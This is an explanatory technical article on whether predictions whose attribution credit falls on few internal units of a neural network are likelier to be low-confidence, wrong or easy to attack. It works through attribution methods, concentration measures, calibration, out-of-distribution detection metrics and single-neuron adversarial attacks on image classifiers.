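# Concentrated Attributions as Warning Signs of Fragile or Erroneous Predictions

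## Attributions, internal units and the proposed warning sign

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output by passing numbers through layers of small internal parts. An attribution method divides the credit for one output among either the features of the input (pixels or words) or those internal parts. Sometimes hundreds of parts share the credit, and sometimes a handful get nearly all of it. There are reasons to suspect that a prediction resting on few internal parts is more likely to be low in confidence, easy to overturn with a small change to the input, or wrong, which would make concentrated credit a warning sign. There are also reasons to suspect the reverse. Computing an attribution does not require knowing the right answer, so a dependable link in either direction would help people decide which of a model's outputs to trust.

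### Units, activations and attributions

Take a small classifier that labels photographs as cat or dog, and suppose that its last internal layer has four units. A unit is an internal part of a network to which one can give credit separately. For each photograph, every unit produces a number, its activation. A fixed weight, which training has set, determines how far that activation pushes the final score toward cat (above zero) or dog (below zero). For one photograph of a cat on a lawn, the sums might run like this:

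| What the unit responds to | Activation | Weight | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed ears | 2.0 | +1.5 | +3.0 |
| Whiskers | 0.4 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| A leash | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Grass | 6.0 | 0 | 0 |

The right-hand column shows attributions, which are scores for how much each unit (or, in other cases, each input feature) contributed to one particular output. The contributions add up to 2.2, so the answer is cat. The grass unit contributes nothing despite having the highest activation of the four, because cats and dogs both turn up on lawns and training left its weight at zero. The leash unit is also active, but it counts against the answer.

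In real networks, a unit's activation can be a poor guide to its effect on the output. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, tested this by ablation, which means switching off or replacing a unit to see how the output changes. Their units were the filters of an image classifier, each of which scans the whole picture for one pattern. Over 100 images, a filter's activation had a correlation of only 0.07 with the drop in the score after the filter was removed. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, found that some highly active units in ResNet-50, another image classifier, suppress the output. They also found that contributions were concentrated in fewer units than activations were. Activation sparsity, where a few units carry most of the activity, is therefore a different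 property from attribution concentration, where a few units receive most of the credit.

Studies also define units differently. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) used single neurons in a simple network and whole feature maps (the grid of activations that one filter produces) in image networks. In language models, the units may be attention heads, which move information between words, or the features of a transcoder. A transcoder is a substitute for one layer's computation that uses few, more interpretable features at a time. Ten units are 0.2% of five thousand filters but 5% of two hundred attention heads, so the same count can mean very different degrees of concentration.

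Multiplying activation by weight works in the toy classifier because the score is a linear function of the four units. Even in a linear model, though, one could measure either the output's sensitivity to an input, which is the slope, or the input's contribution to the output, which is the slope times the input's value. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, imagine a model in which capital after ten years equals 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. With $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, an extra dollar adds $10 if it goes into the second and only $1.05 if it goes into the first, yet the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000.

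In a deep network the slope itself changes from place to place. Dhamdhere and colleagues handle this with a measure they call conductance, which extends a common method for input features, Integrated Gradients, to internal units:

$$C(u)=\sum_i (x_i-b_i)\int_0^1 \left[\frac{\partial F}{\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial x_i}\right]_{b+t(x-b)} dt$$

Here $F$ is the output, $u$ the unit, $x$ the input and $b$ an uninformative baseline such as a black image. As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the calculation moves from the baseline to the input in small steps. It multiplies the effect of a pixel on the unit by the effect of the unit on the output at each step, then adds up the results. The conductances within one layer sum to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline.

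The steps matter because a network's output can level off. Suppose a unit's value is $2x$ and the output is that value capped at 1. At $x=1$, a small change in the unit's value doesn't change the output, so the slope is zero even though the unit produced the entire output of 1. Conductance gives the unit a credit of 1.

Ancona and colleagues prove that, unless the model behaves linearly, none of the five attribution methods they compare can match the effect of removing every possible group of features, because one number per feature cannot capture interactions. They also found that one method concentrated its attributions on a few input features in networks with certain activation functions. They suspect the cause is a ratio in the method's formula that can grow extremely large near zero. A concentrated attribution can therefore be an artifact of the formula that doesn't reflect anything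 in the network.

### Confidence and calibration

Classifiers usually convert their scores into probabilities. With two classes, the conversion is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, which turns the cat's score of 2.2 into 0.90. This is the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. On a multiple-choice question, a language model likewise assigns a probability to each option. Asking it to state its confidence in words gives a different score.

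A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 percent of the answers it gives at 80 percent confidence are right. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) computes it by sorting predictions into ten bins by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by bin size. For example, if 60 answers have an average confidence of 0.9 and 42 of them (70 percent) are right, the gap is 0.2. If another 40 have an average confidence of 0.6 and 24 are right, the gap is zero, and the error over all 100 answers is 0.12. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, raised this error by an average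 of 13 percentage points across six open-weight models.

Poor calibration is often easy to repair. *BAS* (2026) reports that recalibrating on held-out questions cut calibration error from 60–90 percent to low single digits for most of the language models it examined, though the repair depends on how closely those questions resemble the ones the model is later asked. The technique, isotonic regression, replaces each confidence with a corrected one but never reverses the order of two answers, so the confidences match the model's accuracy more closely without getting better at separating right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that assigns 70 percent confidence to every answer and gets 70 percent of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidences can't be used to find the mistakes.

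Low confidence is not itself a failure, because a low-confidence prediction may be correct. A link between concentrated attributions and low confidence would also have limited practical use on its own, because most classifiers already output their confidence.

### Errors, attacks and unfamiliar inputs

An ordinary error is a wrong answer to the kind of input the training data covered. The toy classifier makes one if it labels a cat on a leash as a dog.

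An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the model get it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes two pictures of a panda that look identical to people, though a network labels only one of them correctly. Researchers first observed the effect in 2013. Models often make these mistakes with high confidence, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts that the same altered input can fool models with different architectures and training data. A prediction can be correct and still easy to attack, since a small change to the correctly labeled panda may be enough to produce a wrong label. These attacks exploit sensitivity, which corresponds to the slopes in the investment example, while concentration usually describes contributions. The definitions don't guarantee that high sensitivity and concentrated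 contributions occur together.

Inputs unlike the training data are called out-of-distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an airplane shown to a cat-dog classifier. Neither label is correct, but the model's confidence may be high if the airplane shares the features that separate cats from dogs. The model may also have low confidence on a blurred cat, even though cats are familiar to it. Uncertainty about which label fits is therefore separate from uncertainty about whether the input is out-of-distribution, and Li and colleagues argue that much of the detection literature confuses the two. A model can also label an out-of-distribution input correctly, such as a cartoon cat that differs from every training photograph.

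These differences affect which tools work. *TrustLoRA* (2025) treats the misclassification of known classes and the arrival of unknown classes as separate problems that a deployed classifier will face together. According to *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), which cites several earlier comparisons, methods built to detect unfamiliar inputs generally do worse at catching ordinary errors. Showing that attribution patterns reveal adversarial examples would therefore be only weak evidence that they also reveal ordinary errors.

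### AUROC and FPR95

A detector gives each input a suspicion score, and two figures summarize how well the scores work. Suppose a detector sorts 100 familiar and 100 unfamiliar images into three levels of suspicion:

| Suspicion | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 5 |
| Medium | 55 | 15 |
| High | 5 | 80 |

*Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) defines AUROC as the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one, with ties counting half. Across all pairs of one unfamiliar and one familiar image, the unfamiliar image scores higher in 82 percent and ties in 14 percent, so the AUROC is about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tried to detect dogs by their distance from the training data in the network's internal features. The AUROC was 0.537.

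FPR95 is the false alarm rate at the threshold that correctly classifies 95 percent of a target class. Papers differ on which class that is, and the choice can change the figure a great deal. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold to accept 95 percent of the familiar images, and FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images that are also accepted. In the table, that means flagging only high suspicion, which gives an FPR95 of 20 percent. *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2026) instead sets the threshold to catch 95 percent of the unfamiliar samples, and FPR95 is the share of familiar samples wrongly flagged. In the table, catching 95 of the 100 unfamiliar images means flagging medium suspicion as well, which wrongly flags 60 percent of the familiar images and gives the same detector an FPR95 of 60 percent.

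Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, traced both conventions through well-known papers that cite one another and switch between them without explanation. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) mixes them within a single paragraph, defining unfamiliar images as the positive class and then setting its FPR95 threshold on the familiar ones. An FPR95 figure is hard to interpret, and risky to compare with another, unless the reader knows which class the 95 percent refers to.

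### Three versions of the hypothesis

The claim that concentration signals trouble changes its meaning with what one compares.

- Between models: a model that relies on few units is more fragile than one that spreads the work.
- Between inputs to one model: the inputs with the more concentrated attributions are the riskier ones.
- Between answers to one question: of several candidate answers, the one with the more concentrated attribution is likelier to be wrong.

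Evidence from comparing models does not establish how inputs compare within one model. Suppose a training method produces a model that has more concentrated attributions than other models on every input and also resists attack better. This counts against the hypothesis that concentrated attributions signal fragility, but within that model, the inputs with the most concentrated attributions could still be the easiest to attack.

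Concentration might also track how hard a question is rather than whether a particular answer is correct. Suppose a language model's attributions spread over 40 units on easy questions and 10 on hard ones, whatever answer it gives. Since most mistakes occur on hard questions, concentration would flag mistakes fairly well across a mixed set. But it wouldn't help choose between two answers to the same hard question, because both would rest on 10 units.

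A prediction that relies on only a few units may be fragile because it may have no backup if one fails. Switching off the ears unit in the toy classifier lowers the score from 2.2 to −0.8, which changes the answer to dog. If five units had each contributed a fifth of the same credit, losing one would not have changed the answer. Morcos and colleagues offer a related but different intuition for whole models. A network that memorizes its training labels uses more of its capacity, so a random ablation is more likely to damage something it depends on. Their intuition concerns networks in which many units matter, not predictions whose credit is concentrated in a few units.

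Concentrated attributions may instead reflect clear evidence. A classifier may need only plainly visible pointed ears to recognize a cat, while in a murky picture it might rely on small contributions from many features. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that for every image they examined, 5 to 10 of 5,484 filters accounted for the classification, whereas in a network that scored the sentiment of reviews, a relatively large number of filters mattered for every input. Because a few dominant filters were normal in that image classifier, only an unusual degree of concentration could serve as a warning sign there.

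## How concentration is measured

To measure how concentrated the attributions for one prediction are, an analyst picks the units and the output to explain, computes an attribution for each unit, decides how to treat negative scores, converts the scores into shares of a total, and reduces the shares to one number. The choice made at each step can make the attributions for the same prediction look more or less concentrated.

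### Choosing the units and the output

Comparing units within one layer is safest, because pooling several layers counts the same evidence more than once. For example, an edge detector in an early layer can receive credit for the same part of the score as the ear detector it feeds.

Measured concentration also depends on the size of the units. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the language model Gemma-2-2B has 234 components, such as attention heads, but 239,616 neurons in its MLPs, the blocks that process each token (a word or piece of a word) separately. Researchers can also divide a model using sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's activations as a combination of learned features, only a few of them active at a time. In the same study, between about 10,700 and 31,100 of these features had a nonzero attribution on each example.

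The output to explain is usually the raw score of one answer. Ancona and colleagues note that researchers tend to use the score of the correct class, but the correct class is unknown at runtime, so a monitor has to use the score of the model's own answer.

Credit can also be assigned for the difference between two scores, and the measured concentration can then be very different. Suppose three units add 4, 0.5 and 0.5 to the cat score, and only the first affects the dog score, also adding 4. The first unit gets 80 percent of the credit for the cat score but none of the credit for the difference between cat and dog, which the other two units share equally.

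Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, subtract a unit's average contribution over all classes from its contribution to each class. A unit that raises every class's score equally doesn't change the probabilities, so it gets no credit.

### Computing the attributions

Gradient times activation multiplies a unit's activation $a_u$ by the slope of the output $F$ with respect to that activation:

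$$A_u=a_u\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_u}$$

Scoring all units takes one forward pass, which runs the network on the input, and one backward pass, which calculates the slopes. The method assumes that the slope stays the same down to an activation of zero. If a unit adds to the output only the amount by which its activation exceeds 1, an activation of 1.1 adds 0.1 to the output but receives a score of 1.1.

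Integrated gradients instead averages the slope along a path from a baseline $b$ to the input $x$. The score of input feature $i$ is

$$IG_i=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1\left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\right|_{b+t(x-b)}dt$$

Conductance is the version for internal units. Shrikumar and colleagues prove that it is the same as applying integrated gradients along the path that a layer's activations follow as the input moves away from the baseline. This gives a simple approximation with $n$ steps:

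$$C(u)\approx\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial u}\right|_{x^{(k)}}\left[u(x^{(k)})-u(x^{(k-1)})\right]$$

Each step multiplies the current slope by the change in the unit's activation, so the method needs about $n$ forward and backward passes. On a small network that reads handwritten digits, ten steps took 564 seconds, while multiplying a single slope by the difference from the baseline took 14 seconds. Shrikumar and colleagues note, however, that better batching would speed up their method.

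An ablation score is the drop in the output after replacing one unit's activation:

$$A_u=F(x)-F(x\text{ with }u\text{ replaced})$$

This needs an extra forward pass per unit, which means 5,484 passes for the image classifier Dhamdhere and colleagues studied and 239,616 for the neurons of Gemma-2-2B.

A Shapley value is the average effect of switching a unit on, taken over every order in which one could switch on all $n$ units:

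$$\phi_u=\sum_{S\not\ni u}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[F(S\cup\{u\})-F(S)\right]$$

Here $F(S)$ is the output with only the units in the set $S$ switched on. An exact calculation needs the output for every possible set, which means 1,024 sets for ten units and about $3\times10^{70}$ for the 234 components of Gemma-2-2B. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) calls methods that enumerate subsets impractical for images. Sampling random orders takes less computation but gives only an estimate.

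These methods can give completely different measures of concentration. Suppose a model computes its cat score by adding an ears unit and a whiskers unit, capping that sum at 1, and then adding 0.2 times a fur unit. All three activations are 1, and the baseline is 0.

| Method | Ears | Whiskers | Fur | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 100% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 42% |
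| Ablation | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 100% |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 42% |

Removing either the ears unit or the whiskers unit changes nothing, because the other alone reaches the cap. Ablation therefore assigns all the credit to the fur unit, which matters least. This is a problem for the hypothesis that concentrated predictions are fragile because they lack a backup. Here the main evidence has a backup, and that backup is why ablation scores make the prediction look as concentrated as possible.

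Tests on real networks haven't shown that one method is clearly best. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that gradient times activation had a correlation of 0.92 with ablation scores, against 0.79 for conductance. They warn that the test unfairly favors gradient times activation, because removing one filter at a time is much like calculating a slope. Shrikumar and colleagues used attributions to predict the effect of ablating a tenth of a layer's neurons together. In the first layer they tested, the average error was 458 for conductance and 457 for a single slope multiplied by the difference from the baseline, though they don't expect the two methods to perform equally well elsewhere.

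The baseline or replacement value also determines which units can have nonzero scores. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares each input with an altered version of it, so a learned feature that is equally active on both scores zero, even if the output depends on it heavily.

### Negative scores and shares

In the toy classifier with the cat on the lawn, the ears, whiskers and leash units scored +3.0, +0.2 and −1.0. Dividing each score by the total of 2.2 would give the ears unit a share of 136 percent, so the negative score must be handled differently. Dropping it gives the ears unit a share of 94 percent, while taking absolute values gives the ears unit 71 percent and the leash unit 24 percent.

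Keeping only positive scores measures how concentrated the evidence for the answer is. Using absolute values measures how concentrated all the influences are, but Ancona and colleagues point out that taking absolute values hides the difference between evidence for and against the answer. The choice matters most when the evidence for and against the answer nearly cancels out.

The usual next step is to divide each score by the total to get its share. If ten units have scores of 6, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and five zeros, the total is 10 and the nonzero shares are 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 percent. The shares would stay the same if every score were ten times smaller.

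Some studies use a softmax instead, which raises $e$ to the power of each score before dividing by the total. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) uses one in a measure of how narrowly a learned feature's effect falls on particular words. A softmax makes concentration depend on the size of the scores, so the top unit in the example gets 96 percent of the total, but only 16 percent if every score is ten times smaller.

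Adding a constant to every score also changes the measured concentration. If an analyst adds 1 to all ten scores, perhaps to remove negative values, the top unit's share falls from 60 to 35 percent.

### Reducing the shares to one number

The simplest summary is the top-$k$ share, which is the fraction of the total that comes from the $k$ largest scores. In the example, it is 60 percent for $k = 1$ and 80 percent for $k = 2$. It is easy to understand, but it ignores how the credit is distributed within the top $k$ and among the rest.

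The Gini index uses all the shares, sorted from smallest to largest:

$$G=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(2i-n-1)\,p_{(i)}$$

With ten units, the weights $2i-n-1$ run from −9 for the smallest share to +9 for the largest. The five zeros drop out, leaving $(1\times0.05+3\times0.05+5\times0.1+7\times0.2+9\times0.6)/10=0.75$.

Entropy is high when the shares are even and zero when one unit holds everything:

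$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

The entropy $H$ in the example is 1.16. Its exponential, $e^H$, is an effective number of units, here 3.2, so the ten scores are as concentrated as 3.2 equal scores would be. Some studies instead divide $H$ by $\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of scores, which gives a value between 0 and 1.

Another effective number is the inverse of the sum of squared shares, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$. The squares in the example add up to 0.415, which gives 2.4 units. Squaring gives small shares very little weight, so this version is never higher than the one based on entropy.

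The interquartile range is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. Some methods for detecting adversarial examples apply it to attributions. The table compares the example with the two extremes, using the medians of the lower five and upper five scores as the quartiles.

| Measure | Ten equal scores | 6, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and five zeros | One nonzero score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top share | 10% | 60% | 100% |
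| Gini index | 0 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Effective number (entropy) | 10 | 3.2 | 1 |
| Effective number (squared shares) | 10 | 2.4 | 1 |
| Interquartile range | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The interquartile range measures the spread of the middle half of the scores, so it misses a single dominant unit. It is zero at both extremes of concentration. Raising the top score in the example from 6 to 60 would lift that unit's share to 94 percent without changing the interquartile range. Papers often call this quantity dispersion, but low or high dispersion in this sense doesn't imply the opposite level of concentration.

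### Disagreements between measures

Measures that agree on the extremes can rank the cases in between differently. Suppose that in prediction A one unit holds half the credit and nine units share the other half equally, while in prediction B four units hold a quarter each and six hold nothing. A is more concentrated by squared shares, with 3.6 effective units against B's 4. B is more concentrated by entropy, with 4 effective units against A's 6, and by the Gini index, at 0.6 against A's 0.4.

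*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) tested fifteen measures against six desirable properties, and only the Gini index had all six. Two of these properties are that moving credit from a large score to a small one lowers the measure, and that multiplying every score by the same number leaves it unchanged. This is a good argument for the Gini index as a general measure of inequality, but it doesn't establish that the index best predicts errors or attacks.

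Entropy and the Gini index also disagree widely on real attributions. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, applied six attribution methods to six image classifiers and measured how concentrated the credit was across pixels. Their own method, ERIG, was the most concentrated on all six networks by entropy, but an older method, IDGI, was the most concentrated on five of the six by the Gini index. Guided Integrated Gradients was the most spread out on every network by entropy, but always among the three most concentrated by the Gini index.

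Myana and colleagues explain the difference between ERIG and IDGI by the shape of the maps. IDGI produces a few extremely high values over a noisy background, while ERIG has no such peaks but a less noisy background. Entropy and the Gini index may also disagree partly because the researchers computed entropy on a grayscale version of each map and the Gini index on a different rendering, so the two measures used different values.

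The same experiments show that high concentration can result from noise. IDGI's maps overlapped least with the actual objects on all six networks, and Myana and colleagues attribute the maps' concentration to a small number of irregular slopes. Entropy and the Gini index cannot detect this noise, because randomly rearranging a map's pixels leaves both measures unchanged.

The attribution method affects the measured concentration even when the measure stays the same. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) computed the Gini index of absolute pixel scores for an image classifier at several stages of pruning, which removes a network's smallest weights. Integrated gradients gave more concentrated maps than plain slopes at every stage. ERIG has a temperature setting that controls concentration directly, so analysts who use it partly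 choose how concentrated their maps are. A low temperature puts most of the credit on the pixels with the steepest slopes, and a high one spreads it almost evenly.

### Layer width, correlated units and changes of basis

Wider layers tend to have more units with little or no credit, which affects some measures more than others. Adding 990 zeros to the ten-unit example raises the Gini index from 0.75 to 0.9975 and lowers the normalized entropy from 0.50 to 0.17, but leaves both effective numbers unchanged. The Gini index measures how small a fraction of the layer's units receives most of the credit, while an effective number measures how many units do. The effective number is therefore usually better for comparing whether predictions have backup units across layers or models of different widths.

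Correlated units can make these measures understate how much a prediction depends on one feature. Suppose a network has two nearly identical ear detectors, and each gets half the credit a single one would have. In the ten-unit example, splitting the top unit this way lowers the top share from 60 to 30 percent and the Gini index from 0.75 to 0.65, and it raises the effective number by squared shares from 2.4 to 4.3. The prediction still depends on the ears, and a hat that covers them would disable both units at once.

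Concentration also depends on the basis, the set of directions used to divide up a layer's activations. Suppose a layer has two units with activations of 1 and 0 and output weights of 1 and 0. The first unit then contributes 1 to the output and the second contributes nothing. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns both the activations and the weights into 0.71 and 0.71. The output is still 1, but each direction now contributes 0.5, so the effective number has doubled although the network computes the same thing.

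The choice of units can change how concentrated attributions appear. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how the language model Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They ranked units by attribution, kept the top ones, replaced the rest with their average activations, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct form remained. An MLP computes a set of activations and then mixes them into an output vector. Preserving the preference took about 100 times fewer units when the units were activations than when they were entries of the output vector.

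Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the network applies a nonlinear function to each activation separately, which gives the activation axes a special role that the entries of the output vector lack.

The attribution method also mattered. With integrated gradients, which took ten backward passes, neurons were somewhat less sparse than features from sparse autoencoders. With RelP, which replaces the network's nonlinear steps with linear approximations and takes one backward pass, neurons were about as sparse as the features, and about 200 of them recovered nearly all of the model's preference. Arora and colleagues averaged the attributions over 300 pairs of sentences, so these counts describe whole tasks and don't measure how concentration differs from one sentence to another.

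Learned features don't always make attributions more concentrated. Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, trained a language model to diagnose Alzheimer's disease from clinical text. They computed gradient times activation for its last layer, once from the ordinary activations and once through a sparse autoencoder. On a two-way diagnosis, the autoencoder lowered their concentration score from 0.33 to 0.20 for Alzheimer's patients and from 0.25 to 0.17 for healthy people, and the gap between the groups shrank from 0.08 to 0.04. On a three-way diagnosis, the score rose from 0.38 to 0.43 for patients with late mild cognitive impairment and fell for the other two groups, and the gap between patients with late impairment and healthy people grew from 0.11 to 0.20. The autoencoder didn't change the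 order of the groups in either task, but these results show that a change of basis can alter how much more concentrated attributions look for one group of inputs than for another.

### Probabilities, raw scores and confidence

Explaining a probability instead of a raw score builds confidence into the attributions. With two classes, the slope of the probability $p$ with respect to a unit is the slope of the score $s$ times an extra factor:

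$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial a_u}=p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial a_u}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the model's probability is 0.5 and approaches zero as the probability nears 0 or 1. At the toy classifier's probability of 0.90, the ears unit's credit of 3.0 shrinks to 0.27. If a clearer photograph tripled every contribution, the probability would rise to 0.999 and the ears unit's credit would fall to 0.012. Gradient times activation therefore gives confident predictions small attributions because of its formula alone.

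With integrated gradients, the effect is reversed. The attributions add up to the rise in probability from the baseline, so confident predictions get a larger total. A study could therefore find that large attributions go with high or low confidence, depending only on which method it used.

Raw scores avoid the factor $p(1-p)$, and Shrikumar and colleagues use them for a similar reason, to keep the leveling-off of probabilities out of the attributions. But raw scores don't completely remove the link between attributions and confidence. In the toy classifier, the contributions add up to the score, which determines the probability, so larger attributions still tend to mean higher confidence.

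Dividing by the total removes this effect of size, so the top-$k$ share, the Gini index and both effective numbers stay the same when every score shrinks by the same factor. In the clearer photograph, the ears unit has the same share as before, whether the analyst explains the raw score or the probability. The interquartile range, the largest raw attribution and the entropy of a softmax all change with size, so any of them could correlate with confidence even if the distribution of credit never changed.

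With more than two classes, the slope of the probability $p_c$ of the chosen class is

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial a_u}=p_c(1-p_c)\left[\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial a_u}-\sum_{j\neq c}\frac{p_j}{1-p_c}\,\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial a_u}\right]$$

The factor in front is again the same for every unit, so it cancels out of the shares. The bracket compares the chosen class with an average of its rivals, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. Two photographs classified as cats with the same evidence and confidence can therefore give different shares if the main rival is a fox in one and a rabbit in the other. Explaining the raw score of the chosen class avoids this, but also credits units that raise the rivals' scores just as much.

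## Does reliance on few units make a prediction easier to attack?

A prediction that relies on few units can be easy or hard to attack, depending partly on what the attacker can change. For example, consider two models whose scores are weighted sums of ten units, all with an activation of 1. The even model gives every unit a weight of 1, while the lopsided model gives one unit a weight of 10 and the other nine a weight of 0. Both scores are 10, but the effective number of units is ten in the even model and one in the lopsided model. The table gives the drop in each score, or the typical change in the case of noise.

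| What happens to the units | Even model | Lopsided model |
|---|---|---|
| The most important unit goes silent | 1 | 10 |
| Independent noise of size $s$ disturbs every unit | 3.2$s$ | 10$s$ |
| An attacker spends a total Euclidean budget of $e$ | 3.2$e$ | 10$e$ |
| An attacker moves every unit by $e$ | 10$e$ | 10$e$ |

Silencing a unit removes its contribution, which is 1 in the even model and 10 in the lopsided one. Noise on the even model's ten units partly cancels out. The variances add up to $10s^2$, so the score typically changes by $\sqrt{10}\,s$, or about $3.2s$. In the lopsided model, the noise on the single unit is multiplied by ten with nothing to cancel it, so the score typically changes by $10s$.

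The even model gives ten units a weight of 1 each, and the lopsided model gives one unit a weight of 10 and the others 0. If the attack has a Euclidean limit, meaning that the square root of the sum of the squared changes can be at most $e$, the best attack changes each unit in proportion to its weight. In the even model, it moves each unit by $e/\sqrt{10}$ and changes the score by $\sqrt{10}\,e$. In the lopsided model, it moves only the heavily weighted unit and changes the score by $10e$. If the attacker can instead move every unit by $e$, the score changes by $e$ times the sum of the absolute weights, which is $10e$ in both models. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that neural networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave linearly. The even model shows how this can happen, because many small changes add up to a large one.

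The example compares two models, but the answer changes when we compare two inputs to the same model. Suppose the even model receives an input that gives one unit an activation of 10 and the other nine an activation of 0. The score is still 10, but one unit now gets all the credit, and silencing it would lower the score by 10 instead of 1. The noise and both attacks would change the score by the same amount as before, because their effects depend on the weights, which haven't changed. In a linear model, two inputs with the same score are equally easy to attack, however concentrated their credit is. Deep networks have different slopes at different inputs, so concentration could predict vulnerability in them, but only if concentrated credit tends to occur where slopes are steep.

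Attackers also usually change pixels rather than internal units, so a unit with a large weight is a weak point only if a small change to the image can alter its activation.

### Attacks aimed at sensitive neurons

Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, define a neuron's sensitivity by the smallest change in its output that would change the model's answer. For neurons that feed directly into the class scores, this is

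$$\Delta=\frac{s_c-s_r}{w_r-w_c}$$

Here $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the raw scores of the correct class and a rival class, and $w_c$ and $w_r$ are the neuron's weights for those classes. A small $\Delta$ means the neuron is sensitive.

The formula doesn't contain the neuron's activation, so sensitivity differs from credit. Suppose the toy cat-dog classifier had a fifth unit that detects a dog's muzzle, with a weight of −10 and an activation of 0 on the photograph of the cat. It would contribute nothing to the score of 2.2 and leave the concentration unchanged. But raising its activation by just over 0.22 would change the answer to dog, so it would be by far the most sensitive unit.

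Suri and Evans attacked networks through one neuron at a time. They calculated what the network would output if that neuron changed by $\Delta$, then searched for a slightly altered image that produces this output. They compared this with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the model's error. They tested both ordinary models and adversarially trained models, which are trained on attacked inputs. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded when the attacker could change every pixel by a small fixed amount. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet is larger and more varied.

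| Model | PGD | Most sensitive neuron | Any of the 16 most sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 99.9 | 34.1 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 50.7 | 15.7 | 47.9 |
| CIFAR-10, sensitivity penalty | 49.5 | 27.4 | 66.9 |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 99.9 | 98.1 | 100 |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 62.3 | 31.9 | 48.6 |

Aiming at one neuron was almost as effective as PGD on the ordinary ImageNet model, but only about a third as effective on the ordinary CIFAR-10 model. In the last column, an attack on an image counts as successful if any of 16 separate attempts succeeds.

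These attacks may not work through the neuron they target. The search tries to match an output, and an altered image can produce that output by moving many neurons at once. One of Suri and Evans's observations suggests this. About a hundred of the 512 neurons they ranked hardly vary across the dataset, so no input is likely to move them by $\Delta$. Attacks aimed at those neurons still found images that fooled the model.

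The sensitivity penalty tests the hypothesis more directly. Suri and Evans add two terms to the training objective. One penalizes any neuron that has a much larger weight for one class than for the others. The other penalizes any neuron that supplies a large share of the difference between two class scores, and so in effect penalizes concentrated attributions. With both terms, the CIFAR-10 model was 92.9 percent accurate, compared with 93.0 percent for the ordinary model, while PGD's success rate fell from 99.9 to 49.5 percent. Adversarial training gave about the same protection but lowered accuracy to 78.3 percent. Under a Euclidean budget, both terms together cut PGD's success rate from 97.8 to 40.8 percent, and either term alone cut it to about 60 percent.

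This suggests that spreading credit over more neurons makes a model harder to attack, but the PGD results probably overstate the protection. On the penalized model, the 16 single-neuron attacks together succeeded more often than PGD (66.9 against 49.5 percent), so PGD missed many adversarial examples. Images that Suri and Evans made to fool an ordinary model also often fooled the penalized one. *Adversarial Robustness via Stochastic Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity* (Fidel, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes how many earlier defenses flattened or scrambled the gradients that attacks follow, and how attacks designed for those defenses then broke most of them. Suri and Evans don't report an attack designed for their penalty.

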